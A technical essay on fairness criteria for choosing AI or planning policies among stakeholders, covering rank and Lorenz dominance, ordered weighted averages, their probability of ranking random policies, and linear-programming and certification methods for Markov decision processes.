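In her example, one policy gives 20 per cent of people a utility of 1, 50 per cent a utility of 4, 29 per cent a utility of 6 and 1 per cent a utility of 7. Another policy gives everyone 4. The unequal policy has the higher mean, at 4.01. To apply rank weights, she starts with the 1 point that everybody gets and adds each further benefit, weighted by the importance of the group that gets it. If a group's importance is the square of its share of the population, the three extra points that go to the top 80 per cent count 0.64 each, the next two, which go to the top 30 per cent, count 0.09 each, and the last, which goes to the top 1 per cent, counts 0.0001. The total is 3.10, so the unequal policy ranks below the equal one, which scores 4. Squaring the shares is the same as setting δ to 2 in the S-Gini family.

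This reasoning could also guide the choice of weights. According to Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak would give the person behind the veil the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. This limits the choice of weights but doesn't settle their exact values, because reasonable people can disagree about how much caution is too much. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, notes that Buchak's defence also relies on Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances.

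Nebel objects that the argument fails when the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a fair coin toss determines what happens to Cat and Dan under two plans.

| Plan | Heads (Cat, Dan) | Tails (Cat, Dan) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20, 20 | 50, 10 |
| Second | 20, 15 | 60, 20 |

Both of them should prefer the second plan. Cat never does worse under it and may do better, and Dan faces an even chance of 15 or 20 instead of 10 or 20. But with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the first plan scores 20 whichever way the coin lands, and the second scores 16.25 or 30. If society is as cautious about these scores as Cat and Dan are about their own prospects, it gives the lower score a weight of 0.75. The second plan then gets 19.69, which is less than 20, so society chooses the first plan even though both people prefer the second.

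Applying the weights to each person's overall prospects avoids this result, but Nebel shows that it can recommend a plan whose distribution is worse whichever way the coin lands. These cases are a strong objection to deriving rank weights from the veil, but a weaker one to using an OWA to compare utility vectors that are already settled.

Buchak's *Relative Priority* offers a defence that does not need the veil. The strength of a chain depends mostly on its weakest links, although a strong link does not weaken the others. She thinks the goodness of a society likewise depends more on how its worse-off members fare, although nobody's life goes worse merely because others are better off. On this view, a third person's level can properly affect the comparison between (4, 4) and (2, 9), because it determines how much the other two people contribute to the whole.

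The hard case for Buchak is Derek Parfit's divided world, in which two groups do not know of each other's existence. It seems odd that the right choice for one group should depend on how the other is doing. Buchak replies that what is best for the first group and what is best for everyone together are separate questions, each with a single answer. She accepts the drawback that someone must decide whose good is at issue.

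In a specification, that decision is the list of stakeholders. If the list contains only the two people who would get (4, 4) or (2, 9), and the weights keep the ratio of 0.6 to 0.3, then (2, 9) wins by 4.33 to 4. Adding a third person who has 0 under both policies makes (4, 4) win. Whoever draws up the list can therefore change which policy is chosen by adding someone the choice does not affect.

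## How many policies each comparison leaves undecided

The four reservoir policies form six pairs. Pareto dominance ranks none of them, rank dominance ranks two, and Lorenz dominance ranks four. The OWA with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 ranks five pairs and ties A with D.

Four invented policies are too few to show how much each step helps in general. One way to find out is to calculate how often each comparison ranks two policies with random utilities.

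### Rank dominance between random policies

If every utility under both policies is an independent draw from one continuous distribution, as in the earlier calculation, Pareto dominance ranks the pair with probability 2^(1−n) for n stakeholders. Each extra stakeholder halves this probability.

For rank dominance, we list the 2n utilities of policies x and y together from highest to lowest, writing X for each of x's utilities and Y for each of y's. All arrangements of n Xs and n Ys are equally likely, because the utilities are all draws from the same distribution. Policy x rank-dominates y exactly when, at every point in the list, there have been at least as many Xs as Ys. If there were ever more Ys, some k-th Y would come before the k-th X, so y's k-th highest utility would exceed x's.

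With two stakeholders, the utilities from policies X and Y can be arranged in six ways. X rank-dominates Y in XXYY and XYXY, and Y rank-dominates X in YYXX and YXYX. Neither policy dominates in XYYX or YXXY, so rank dominance ranks the pair with probability 4/6.

The general count is known as the ballot problem, because it also gives the chance that one of two candidates who finish level never trails while the votes are counted. An arrangement fails if the Xs fall behind at some point. When they first do, there is one more Y than X so far. Swapping Xs and Ys in the rest of the arrangement gives one with n − 1 Xs and n + 1 Ys. Every arrangement with those numbers comes from exactly one failing arrangement, because its Ys must go ahead somewhere, and swapping the letters after the first place they do recovers the original. The number of failing arrangements is therefore the number of ways to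 place n − 1 Xs among 2n positions, which is n/(n + 1) of all arrangements of n Xs and n Ys.

So x rank-dominates y with probability 1/(n + 1). The number of successful arrangements is the n-th Catalan number. By symmetry y rank-dominates x equally often, and rank dominance ranks the pair with probability

2/(n + 1).

| Stakeholders | Pareto dominance | Rank dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
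| 10 | 0.0020 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 × 10⁻³⁰¹ | 0.0020 |

The shape of the distribution makes no difference. On a menu of 1,000 random policies with 30 stakeholders, Pareto dominance would rank 0.0009 pairs on average, and rank dominance would rank about 32,000, so the average policy would be rank-dominated by 32 others. With 1,000 stakeholders, it would be rank-dominated by one. Many policies could still be undominated, because a few poor ones may account for most of the ranked pairs.

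The probability falls slowly because neighbouring ranks tend to favour the same policy. *Some indices to measure departures from stochastic order* (del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán, 2018) cites Chung and Feller's 1949 theorem that, under the same assumptions, the number of ranks at which x is ahead is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n. By contrast, with 100 stakeholders, the number who prefer x lies between 40 and 60 about 96 per cent of the time.

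In 1876, Charles Darwin asked Francis Galton about two samples of 15 measurements each. Galton sorted both samples and found one ahead at 13 of the 15 ranks, which he took as good evidence of a real difference. By the theorem, a lead at 13 or more ranks has probability 3/16 when there is no real difference.

A specification could use the theorem by tolerating a few exceptions. With 100 stakeholders, one policy is ahead at 95 or more ranks in about 12 per cent of random pairs, and at all 100 ranks in 2 per cent. But the five exceptions might be the five worst-off stakeholders, so such a rule would have to specify which ranks may be exceptions.

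### Lorenz dominance between random policies

Lorenz dominance ranks every pair of policies that rank dominance does, and how many more it ranks depends on the distribution of utilities. In one example, two stakeholders' utilities are drawn independently from an exponential distribution, in which low utilities are common and high ones rare. The lower utility and the gap between the two are then independent. Lorenz dominance fails to rank a pair only if one policy leads in the lower utility and the other's lead in the gap is more than twice as large. This happens in a quarter of pairs, so Lorenz dominance ranks three-quarters of them. Rank dominance ranks two-thirds.

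The best results for large numbers concern vectors with equal totals. Mathematicians call Lorenz dominance between such vectors majorization, and they say that the less equal vector majorizes the more equal one. Physicists study it because it determines which quantum states they can convert into which others. Cunden, Facchi and colleagues (2021), in *Generic aspects of the resource theory of quantum coherence*, drew two vectors uniformly from all lists of n non-negative numbers that sum to 1. They proved that the probability of the first majorizing the second tends to zero as n grows. They also simulated a million pairs for values of n from 2 to 1,024, and the results fit a decline in proportion to

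n^(−0.405).

This is the probability in one direction, so the chance that Lorenz dominance ranks the pair either way is twice as large. With ten times as many stakeholders, the chance of Lorenz dominance falls by about 60 per cent, and the chance of rank dominance, in the model with free totals, falls by about 90 per cent.

Because all policies in this model have the same total, rank dominance cannot rank any two of them. A policy that is at least as high at every rank and higher at one would have a higher total. Every ranking by Lorenz dominance in this model therefore comes from the transfer principle. With two stakeholders, Lorenz dominance ranks every pair of policies, since the more even split always dominates. With three, integrating over the possible vectors gives a probability of three-quarters that it ranks a pair.

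The proof uses only the lowest ranks. When n is large, one policy's lead at successive ranks, counting from the bottom, behaves like a random walk, which goes up or down by an independent random amount at each step. Its lead in the running totals is the sum of the walk's positions so far. This policy is ahead at the lowest rank with probability 1/2. Requiring it to be ahead in the total of the two lowest ranks as well reduces the probability only to 5/12, because a policy that starts ahead carries its lead into the next total. But this sum is certain to fall below zero eventually, so the probability that the policy is ahead in every total goes to zero as more ranks are included.

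The same argument works without equal totals if, for example, the utilities are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 10. The lowest of many such draws behave in the same way, so incomparability returns here too.

The probability that Lorenz dominance can rank two random policies falls as n grows, but its rate of decline is harder to prove. *Entangled states are typically incomparable* (Jain, Kwan and Michelen, 2024) gave the first explicit upper bound for the equal-totals model, a constant times (n/log n)^(−1/16). To halve that bound, n/log n has to grow 65,536-fold. The probability falls much faster in simulations, and Jain and colleagues presume that their exponent is not the best possible.

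These probabilities depend a good deal on sorting. If we instead compare running totals in a fixed order of stakeholders, such as the date each district joined the network, the one-directional probability is exactly 1/n. *Relative volume of comparable pairs under semigroup majorization* (Cunden, Czartowski and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any continuous distribution over vectors with equal totals that is symmetric across stakeholders.

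They also found that most of the incomparable pairs are nearly tied when each vector's entries are added up from the best-off stakeholder downwards. For any fixed tolerance, such as 5 per cent, the chance that all of one vector's running totals come within that tolerance of the other's tends to 1, though slowly, as the number of independent draws grows. With enough draws, every policy has almost the same sorted profile, so there is little to choose between them.

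This is less reassuring for anyone who cares mainly about the worst-off. The lowest utilities under two policies differ by more than 5 per cent in about 97 per cent of pairs, however many stakeholders there are. These utilities are very small in this model, so the absolute differences are small too. But a specification that ignores differences below 5 per cent would get different results depending on whether it adds up utilities starting from the highest or from the lowest.

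Having more policies to choose from helps only a little. In *Extreme value statistics for majorisation partial orders*, Bisi, Cunden and colleagues (2026) considered an ideal vector built from the best running total at each rank across a random menu of policies. They showed that even this vector comes close to equality only if the menu grows faster than exponentially with the number of stakeholders.

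### Two decision processes

Real policies are not independent draws, so how well Lorenz dominance works depends on the structure of the decision problem. Two small processes from Perny and colleagues show that it can be extremely effective or nearly useless.

The first example is the series of prizes described earlier, in which N decisions between two stakeholders produce 2^N Pareto-undominated vectors with the same total. Sorting only pairs each vector with the one that swaps the two stakeholders' utilities. Lorenz dominance eliminates all but the two most even vectors. With ten decisions, these are (511, 512) and (512, 511), which anonymity makes equally good, so only one sorted vector remains from the 1,024 candidates.

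In the second process, the second stakeholder starts with a large gift, and every prize is worth twice as much to that stakeholder as to the first. The vectors are

(x, 3 × 2^N − 2x), for x = 0, 1, …, 2^(N−1) − 1.

For N = 3 the gift is 18 and there are two decisions. One gives either 1 point to the first stakeholder or 2 to the second, and the other gives either 2 to the first or 4 to the second.

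| Utility vector | Lorenz vector |
|---|---|
| (0, 24) | (0, 24) |
| (1, 22) | (1, 23) |
| (2, 20) | (2, 22) |
| (3, 18) | (3, 21) |

The first stakeholder is always worse off, and each point given to that stakeholder takes two points from the other. Each one-point rise in the minimum therefore lowers the total by one, so no vector Lorenz-dominates another. The number of undominated vectors doubles with each extra decision, as it does under Pareto dominance in the first process. The two cases differ in whether helping the worse-off stakeholder reduces the total. Water lost on the way to a distant district would have the same effect as the doubled prizes.

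An official cannot choose from a list of half a billion policies, but many of them differ very little. Perny and colleagues therefore look for a cover, a smaller set of policies that represents all the undominated ones within a tolerance ε. For a Lorenz cover, every undominated policy x must have some policy y in the set with

(1 + ε)Lₖ(y) ≥ Lₖ(x) for every k.

A Pareto cover does the same with the utilities themselves. A general method for finding covers divides the space of vectors into a grid and keeps at most one policy per cell. This method can leave redundant policies. With two stakeholders, a more careful method finds the smallest possible cover. These are the sizes for the second process with N = 30.

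| Cover | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, from a grid | 361 | 194 | 135 | 104 |
| The same, after removing Lorenz-dominated policies | 16 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Lorenz, from a grid | 17 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Smallest Pareto cover | 15 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| The same, after removing Lorenz-dominated policies | 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Smallest Lorenz cover | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With no tolerance, the formula gives 2²⁹ vectors, about 537 million, although Perny and colleagues list 2³⁰. A tolerance of 20 per cent reduces the choice to one policy. This can be any policy whose minimum is at least five-sixths of the highest minimum, because every policy in this process has a total that is at least five-sixths of the highest total.

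A utilitarian would object to giving up so much of the total, so choosing the tolerance is partly a value judgement. The guarantee also weakens as stakeholders are added. With two stakeholders and 20 prizes in the first process, 146 policies are enough to cover more than a million Pareto-optimal ones within 10 per cent. The corresponding bound for n stakeholders is 146 to the power n − 1, or about 3 million for four districts.

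### Income distributions and shared gains

Economists have found real income distributions much easier to rank than random vectors. Bishop, Formby and Thistle (1991), in *Rank dominance and international comparisons of income distributions*, applied both criteria to two international data sets. Moore reports, in *Ranking income distributions using the geometric mean and a related general measure*, that rank dominance ordered about 75 to 78 per cent of the pairs of countries in their study and generalized Lorenz dominance about 82 to 84 per cent. For random draws, rank dominance would order only 18 per cent of pairs with as few as ten ranks. Even so, Japan's distribution, which dominated 16 others, could not be ranked against 9.

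*International Comparisons of Welfare and Poverty* (Bishop, Formby and Smith, 1993) later compared ten western countries, using statistical tests to allow for sampling error. Rank dominance ordered just over half of the pairs, a smaller share than in the earlier study, and Lorenz dominance ordered another quarter. One would expect this if countries with similar average incomes differ mostly in how they distribute them, though the tests may also explain part of the difference between the studies.

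According to the passage that Moore quotes, much of the power of Lorenz dominance in the 1991 data came from a preference for higher incomes rather than for equality. Incomes at every rank tend to be higher in a rich country than in a poor one. The random model removes this systematic advantage by drawing both vectors from the same distribution, so any difference between them is due to chance.

Having many stakeholders makes rank dominance likely, rather than unlikely, when one policy has even a small shared advantage. Suppose one policy's utilities are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 9, and a better-run policy's are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 1 and 10. Each stakeholder prefers the better-run policy with probability of about 0.6, so the chance that all 100 stakeholders prefer it is about 1 in 10²². But chance variation at each rank shrinks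 as stakeholders are added, while the one-point advantage stays the same. By a standard approximation, the better-run policy rank-dominates the other about three-quarters of the time with 100 stakeholders and more than 99.9 per cent of the time with 1,000.

Stakeholders' interests are often correlated in this way. Fixing leaks gives nearly every district more water, and fewer bus breakdowns help most passengers. Pareto dominance also decides more comparisons in such cases than it does when interests are independent, but a few losers are enough to block it, while a comparison of sorted utilities can still rank the policies.

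The income figures probably overstate how much sorted comparison would settle among the AI policies a good planner proposes. A list of countries includes poor ones, much as an unfiltered menu of policies includes badly run ones. A planner that searches for efficient policies will already have eliminated avoidable waste, leaving candidates on which interests conflict.

Galand and Lust (2015), in *Multiagent Fair Optimization with Lorenz Dominance*, provide some evidence of this. They tested the problem of choosing items within a limited capacity when two agents value the items differently. In ten instances with 100 items and unrelated valuations, an average of 148 solutions were Pareto-undominated. An average of 12 of these were also Lorenz-undominated, with a range of 4 to 49. In ten instances with 600 items and positively correlated valuations, the averages were 74 and 20. The share of Pareto-undominated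 solutions that were also Lorenz-undominated was therefore 27 per cent with correlated valuations, compared with 8 per cent with unrelated ones. Correlation may not be the whole explanation, because the two groups also differed in the number of items.

### Ties under an ordered weighted average

An OWA decides every comparison except ties. If its weights are positive and utilities are independent draws from a continuous distribution, ties have probability zero. Raising any one utility raises its policy's score, so if all the other utilities are fixed, at most one value of the remaining utility makes the two scores equal.

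Ties are more common when utilities are whole numbers, as with A and D in the reservoir example, and a structured problem can produce them in bulk. In the second process of Perny and colleagues, an OWA with weights w₁ and w₂ gives the vectors the scores

3 × 2^N × w₂ + (w₁ − 2w₂)x.

If w₁ is exactly twice w₂, the second term vanishes and every policy ties. With N = 10, there are 512 such policies, ranging from (0, 3,072) to (511, 2,050). The OWA picks (511, 2,050) if w₁ is even slightly more than twice w₂, and (0, 3,072) if it is slightly less. An official may be unable to say whether a point for the worse-off stakeholder is worth a little more or a little less than two points for the other. The OWA would still give a definite answer, but that answer would depend on how the weights had been rounded.

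## Computing and certifying a policy

The four reservoir policies fit in a small table, but a controller with 50 states and 5 possible actions in each has 5⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁵. No computer can score them one at a time. Linear programming avoids listing them. It maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints, and solvers can handle very many variables. Sorting makes it hard to use here, because the order of the stakeholders depends on the policy, which the solver has yet to find.

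### Replacing sorting with linear constraints

The k-th running total Lₖ is the lowest total utility of any group of k stakeholders. A specification could therefore express Lₖ ≥ η as one linear constraint for each group of k. That works for four districts, but 30 stakeholders form about 155 million groups of 15.

A shorter description gives each stakeholder i a share aᵢ between 0 and 1. Lₖ is the answer to this program:

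minimise a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ, subject to a₁ + … + aₙ = k and 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ 1.

The weighted sum is smallest when each of the k worst-off stakeholders gets a full share and the rest get nothing. This program doesn't yet help with finding a policy, because a set of shares can have a weighted sum above η even when Lₖ is not above η, since the shares might go to the best-off stakeholders.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value that approaches it from the other side. Here the dual is

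maximise kt − (b₁ + … + bₙ), subject to t − bᵢ ≤ uᵢ and bᵢ ≥ 0.

Here t is a threshold, and bᵢ is at least the amount by which stakeholder i's utility falls short of it. Each of the k worst-off stakeholders has a utility of at least t − bᵢ, so their total is at least kt minus the sum of their bᵢ. Subtracting the other stakeholders' bᵢ as well cannot raise the result, so any t and bᵢ that satisfy the constraints give a lower bound on Lₖ. The bound is exact when t is the k-th lowest utility and each bᵢ is as small as the constraints allow.

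Policy C gives the districts (5, 6, 4, 6). With k = 2 and t = 5, only district 3 falls below the threshold, by 1, and the bound is 2 × 5 − 1 = 9, which equals C's second running total. A threshold of 4 gives 8, and a threshold of 7 gives 14 − 7 = 7. A poor choice of t gives a bound below Lₖ, but no choice gives one above it, so finding one t whose bound reaches the target is enough to prove that the policy meets it.

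Perny and colleagues take this program from Ogryczak and Śliwiński's *On solving linear programs with the ordered weighted averaging objective*. Ogryczak and Tamir (2003) use its counterpart for costs, which minimizes the sum of the k largest. Their version needs only one extra variable per cost, plus the threshold.

### The program for a decision process

To search over policies, the solver needs variables in which utilities are linear. The probabilities π(s,a) will not do, because today's choice affects which states occur later. The usual replacement is the occupancy measure y(s,a), the expected number of times that the system takes action a in state s, with later days discounted. For every state s it must satisfy

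Σₐ y(s,a) − γ Σₛ′ Σₐ y(s′,a) p(s′,a,s) = μ(s),

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. In other words, visits to a state consist of starts there and discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Stakeholder i's utility is then the sum of rᵢ(s,a) y(s,a) over all states and actions, which is linear in y. Dividing y(s,a) by the total for state s recovers the policy.

Perny and colleagues combine the two parts. Given targets η₁ to ηₙ₋₁ for the running totals, their program maximises total utility subject to

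- the equation above for every state, with y(s,a) ≥ 0;
- the definition of each stakeholder's utility uᵢ;
- ktₖ − (b₁ₖ + … + bₙₖ) ≥ ηₖ for every k from 1 to n − 1;
- tₖ − bᵢₖ ≤ uᵢ and bᵢₖ ≥ 0 for every i and k.

The printed version of this program omits the required state equations. One sentence in the paper also describes Lₖ as the sum of the k greatest components, but Lₖ is the sum of the k smallest.

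With S states, A actions and n stakeholders, the problem has SA + n² + n − 1 variables and S + n² + n − 1 constraints, not counting non-negativity constraints on some variables. A process with 50 states, 5 actions and 3 stakeholders needs 261 variables and 61 constraints. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 stakeholders, the numbers rise to 20,099 and 11,099, which ordinary solvers can still handle easily. At 1,000 stakeholders, the sorting alone adds about a million variables.

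An OWA fits the same program as an objective. It equals a weighted sum of running totals with coefficients wₖ − wₖ₊₁, so the solver can maximise

Σₖ (wₖ − wₖ₊₁)(ktₖ − Σᵢ bᵢₖ) + wₙ(u₁ + … + uₙ),

where k runs from 1 to n − 1. The weights must not rise from one rank to the next. If they did, as with the median, some coefficient would be negative, and the solver could raise the objective without limit by lowering that tₖ. Such OWAs generally need integer variables.

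Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, use a program with fewer variables. They maximise λ₁ + … + λₙ + ν₁ + … + νₙ subject to

λᵢ + νⱼ ≤ wᵢuⱼ for every rank i and stakeholder j.

If we pair each rank with a different stakeholder and add the n constraints for those pairs, the left sides always sum to the objective. The objective therefore cannot exceed the weighted sum under any pairing, and the lowest such sum is the OWA. For 100 stakeholders, this takes 200 extra variables instead of 9,999, with about the same number of constraints. Chassein and Goerigk point out in *Alternative Formulations for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Objective* that the OWA includes worst-case optimisation as a special case. An engineer who finds the worst case too pessimistic could therefore keep the same kind of program and spread the weight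 over more ranks.

### Randomised and deterministic policies

The reservoir example shows why a solver may return a lottery over policies. Suppose the operator can draw lots among the four policies and judges a lottery by each district's average utility. With weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the best lottery picks C with probability 2/3, D with probability 5/24 and A with probability 1/8. Districts 1, 2 and 3 then average 5.08 each, and district 4 averages 5.88. The lottery scores 5.16, compared with 4.9 for C alone, although whichever policy is drawn gives less even utilities than these averages.

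An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal deterministic policy, because a linear program with a single reward reaches its maximum at a corner of the feasible region, and the corners are deterministic policies. An OWA can reach its maximum between corners, so its optimal policy may have to be randomised. If all the weights are positive, a lottery over at most n deterministic policies is enough, because the utility vectors of randomised policies form a convex polytope in n dimensions and the best point lies on its surface.

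An operator may still want a deterministic policy, because it is more predictable and easier to explain. Perny and colleagues obtain one by adding a variable d(s,a) for each state and action that must be 0 or 1. At most one action per state may have a 1, and

(1 − γ) y(s,a) ≤ d(s,a)

rules out any action marked 0. The factor 1 − γ makes the left side at most 1, because all the occupancies together add up to 1/(1 − γ).

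These 0–1 variables turn the problem into an integer program. Known algorithms solve linear programs in time that grows polynomially with their size, but no such algorithm is known for integer programs in general. Deciding whether any deterministic policy Lorenz-dominates a given vector is NP-hard, so a method that was always fast would also solve many other problems thought to be intractable. Solvers still often do well on particular cases. Golden and Perny, who proposed repeating the Lorenz step, rewrote the assignment of papers to reviewers as an integer program with an OWA objective and solved test instances with standard software.

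Perny and colleagues timed the grid method for covering the Lorenz-undominated policies within a tolerance ε. The method solves one linear program for each cell that an earlier solution doesn't already cover. They compared it with covering the Pareto-undominated policies and then discarding the Lorenz-dominated ones. The test problems had 50 states, 5 actions, 3 objectives and random rewards, and they averaged the times over 10 runs.

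| Tolerance ε | Lorenz cover directly | Through the Pareto cover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.4 seconds | 265.7 seconds |
| 0.1 | 4.8 seconds | 169.4 seconds |
| 0.15 | 4.4 seconds | 126.7 seconds |
| 0.2 | 4.2 seconds | 101.7 seconds |

The direct method was 24 to 49 times faster, partly because its grid is smaller. With three objectives, utilities up to 10,000 and a tolerance of 10 per cent, the Lorenz grid has about 187,000 cells and the Pareto grid about 941,000. The tests used small problems and an office computer of the time, so the speed ratio is more informative than the running times. The number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of stakeholders, which is a reason to choose weights and solve a single program instead of covering the whole undominated set.

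### Proving levels and proving dominance

A verifier rarely has exact utilities. Suppose instead that it has proved that each stakeholder i gets at least ℓᵢ under a policy. Raising anybody's utility never lowers an entry of the sorted vector, so the sorted ℓ is a lower bound on the policy's sorted vector at every rank. Its running totals are therefore lower bounds on the policy's running totals, and its OWA is a lower bound on the policy's OWA for any non-negative weights, including those of the median. A specification such as "the two worst-off districts must have at least 8 between them" can thus be verified without a new proof technique, by proving a lower bound for each district and checking that the two smallest bounds add up to at least 8.

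To show that one policy dominates another, the verifier also needs upper bounds for the second policy. Suppose its estimates of every district's utility under B and C are accurate to within 0.3.

| | Lowest | Two lowest | Three lowest | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, at least | 3.7 | 8.4 | 14.1 | 19.8 |
| B, at most | 1.3 | 5.6 | 10.9 | 19.2 |

C is ahead in every column, so it provably dominates B. Errors accumulate along the row, and the proof fails once the error per district reaches 0.375. However small the error, there is no such proof that C dominates D, because both policies total 21, which puts the lower bound on C's total below 21 and the upper bound on D's above it. Exact arithmetic on the model could establish the tie. A specification that relies on estimates should instead set a tolerance for shortfalls in the total.

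Errors in the world model widen the bounds in the same way. The daily controller in the earlier calculation has about a 96 per cent chance of staying within its model for a year. If a year's utility runs from 0 to 10, each district's true average can differ from the modelled one by at most 10 times the remaining 3.6 per cent, or 0.36. The proof that C dominates B still holds, but only by a small margin. Bounds estimated from simulations weaken differently, because the confidence that they all hold falls as the number of stakeholders grows. If each bound holds with 99.9 per cent confidence, the bounds on 100 stakeholders all hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence.

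Separate bounds can also understate the guaranteed total. Suppose two districts get utilities of (3, 7) in a dry spring and (7, 3) in a wet one, and the verifier has to allow for both. The best separate bounds are 3 and 3, which guarantee a total of only 6, although the total is 10 in either case. Directly proving a bound on the total utility of each group of stakeholders avoids this loss when there are few groups.

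### Proving that no policy scores higher

Lower bounds show only that a policy is good enough. For an OWA with falling weights, a short certificate can also show that it is the best available. The certificate for the reservoir lottery is four fixed weights, one per district: 0.2375, 0.3625, 0.3 and 0.1. With these weights, A, C and D each score 5.1625 and B scores 5.0375, so no lottery over the four can score more than 5.1625.

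The OWA cannot exceed 5.1625 either. It gives the largest rank weight to the lowest utility, the next largest to the next lowest, and so on, which yields the smallest sum of any assignment of those weights to districts. The four fixed weights are a weighted average of two assignments of the rank weights, 13/16 of (0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1) plus 3/16 of (0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1). The OWA of every lottery is therefore at most its fixed-weight score, which is at most 5.1625. The chosen lottery has an OWA of exactly 5.1625.

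The same idea covers a full decision process. Fixed weights qᵢ, again an average of reassigned rank weights, combine the stakeholders' rewards into one. The certificate adds a number V(s) for each state such that

V(s) ≥ Σᵢ qᵢrᵢ(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s,a,s′)V(s′)

for every action a. The average of V over the starting states is then an upper limit on the OWA of every policy. Solvers produce q and V as a by-product of the linear program. An auditor who distrusts the solver can check one inequality for each state and action, which means 250 inequalities in a problem the size of Perny and colleagues' tests. If the weights are positive and strictly falling, the certificate also proves that the policy is Lorenz-undominated.

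### What model checkers can express

Probabilistic model checkers are programs that prove statements about Markov decision processes. Two widely used ones, PRISM and Storm, accept multi-objective queries. A user can ask whether some policy meets several bounds on probabilities and expected rewards at once, ask for the best value of one objective subject to bounds on the others, or ask for an approximation of the Pareto front. If a query supports only undiscounted totals, the user can represent a discount factor γ by ending the process with probability 1 − γ at each step.

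These queries can state a separate minimum for each stakeholder, and the sorted guarantees then follow by arithmetic. They have no operator for sorting, but a user can express lower bounds on a Lorenz vector by defining one reward for each group. Four districts form 15 groups, so a complete set of targets requires 15 bounds, but twenty stakeholders form more than a million groups, which makes the query impractical. The compact program with thresholds and shortfalls would remove that limit, because model checkers can already solve these queries by linear programming over occupancy measures. However, somebody would have to add the extra constraints to the tool or write the linear program separately.

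The task is much easier if the policy is already fixed, because only a Markov chain remains and solving one set of linear equations per stakeholder gives the utilities.

### Identical stakeholders

The number of states usually limits computation more than the number of stakeholders does. If 100 machines can each be in one of 3 conditions, the system has 3¹⁰⁰ states, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is too many to give each one a variable in a linear program.

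Tu and colleagues avoid this for problems made of identical parts that share limited resources, such as machines that need the same repair crews. Every part must have the same states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, use resources in the same way, and have the same chance of each starting position. Maximising a generalized Gini function then reduces to maximising the plain sum, provided the policy is permutation-invariant, meaning that swapping two parts' situations swaps what the policy does to them.

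To see why, take two identical clinics and one delivery a day. A policy that always supplies clinic 1 gives utilities of (10, 0). Relabelling the clinics turns it into a policy that gives (0, 10). Averaging the two occupancy measures yields a permutation-invariant policy that gives (5, 5). With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the score rises from 2.5 to 5. In general, averaging over all relabellings gives everyone the original policy's mean utility. An OWA with falling weights never exceeds the mean and equals it when everyone has the same utility. The best possible score is therefore the best possible mean for any such weights.

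A permutation-invariant policy depends only on how many machines are in each condition, which reduces 3¹⁰⁰ states to 5,151. The reduction also allows older methods for maximising sums, such as Whittle index policies, which score each machine by its condition and repair those with the highest scores.

*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) extends the theorem to a platform that serves identical participants and has its own interests. In the main example, a taxi company sets prices and dispatches drivers. The objective is the platform's reward plus a multiple of a welfare function of the drivers' utilities. It reduces to the platform's reward plus the same multiple of the drivers' mean utility. The welfare function must be concave, not depend on who gets which utility, never fall when a utility rises, and return c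 when every utility equals c. Generalized Gini functions meet these conditions, as does the geometric mean, a rescaled version of the Nash product, but the sum of logarithms fails the last condition.

The optimised policy sets how many drivers should take each action, but a separate rule must choose which ones. Tu and colleagues require this choice to be random and to favour nobody. Breaking ties by licence number would leave the total unchanged but lose the equality that the theorem guarantees.

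Both results are proved, but they apply only when the stakeholders are interchangeable. The reservoir's districts are not interchangeable, and there the plain sum selects A, with a total of 22, while the steep weights select a lottery with a total of 21.125. Even when the stakeholders are identical, the theorem guarantees equal expected utilities but does not limit how unequal utilities can be on a particular run.

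For problems too large to solve exactly even after the reduction, Tu and colleagues train neural networks on the proportions of participants in each state. The theorems establish which problem the networks should solve, but how close the networks come to the optimum has to be measured. The 2026 experiments cover machine replacement and a taxi model based on New York City trip records, and Tu and colleagues report better trade-offs between fairness and efficiency than the benchmark methods.

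### Learned policies

Reinforcement learning finds policies by trial and error, so it can work where the process is too large to write as a linear program. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) adapted it to generalized Gini functions in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They train one network that accepts any list of decreasing weights, so an official can change the weights later without retraining it.

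Three propositions support the method. According to one, the convex coverage set, which contains the policies that maximise some fixed weighted sum of utilities, includes a policy that is also best for the generalized Gini function. This is true only if the set includes mixtures of policies. Suppose the deterministic policies give utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). No fixed weights select (4, 4), but with rank weights of 0.75 on the lower utility and 0.25 on the higher, it scores 4 and the others score 2.5. An even mixture of (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives expected utilities of (5, 5), which scores 5 and belongs to the set. The example also illustrates the paper's result that the best randomised policy is at least as good as any deterministic one.

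The remaining proposition says only that policies with memory do at least as well as policies without it. Suppose two users have received (10, 0) so far, and the system can now give them (0, 10) or (5, 5). With weights of 0.8 on the lower reward and 0.2 on the higher, a learner that counts only future rewards chooses (5, 5), which scores 5 against 2. With past rewards included, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so (0, 10) is better. Siddique and colleagues therefore add past rewards to the network's input. If the specification applies to expected totals from the start, a randomised policy without memory can match any policy with memory, because every policy's occupancy measure satisfies the same linear constraints. Memory helps in the example because the learning rule picks actions one step at a time. For the same reason, the usual convergence argument for this kind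 of learning, which relies on rewards adding up over time, does not apply to an OWA.

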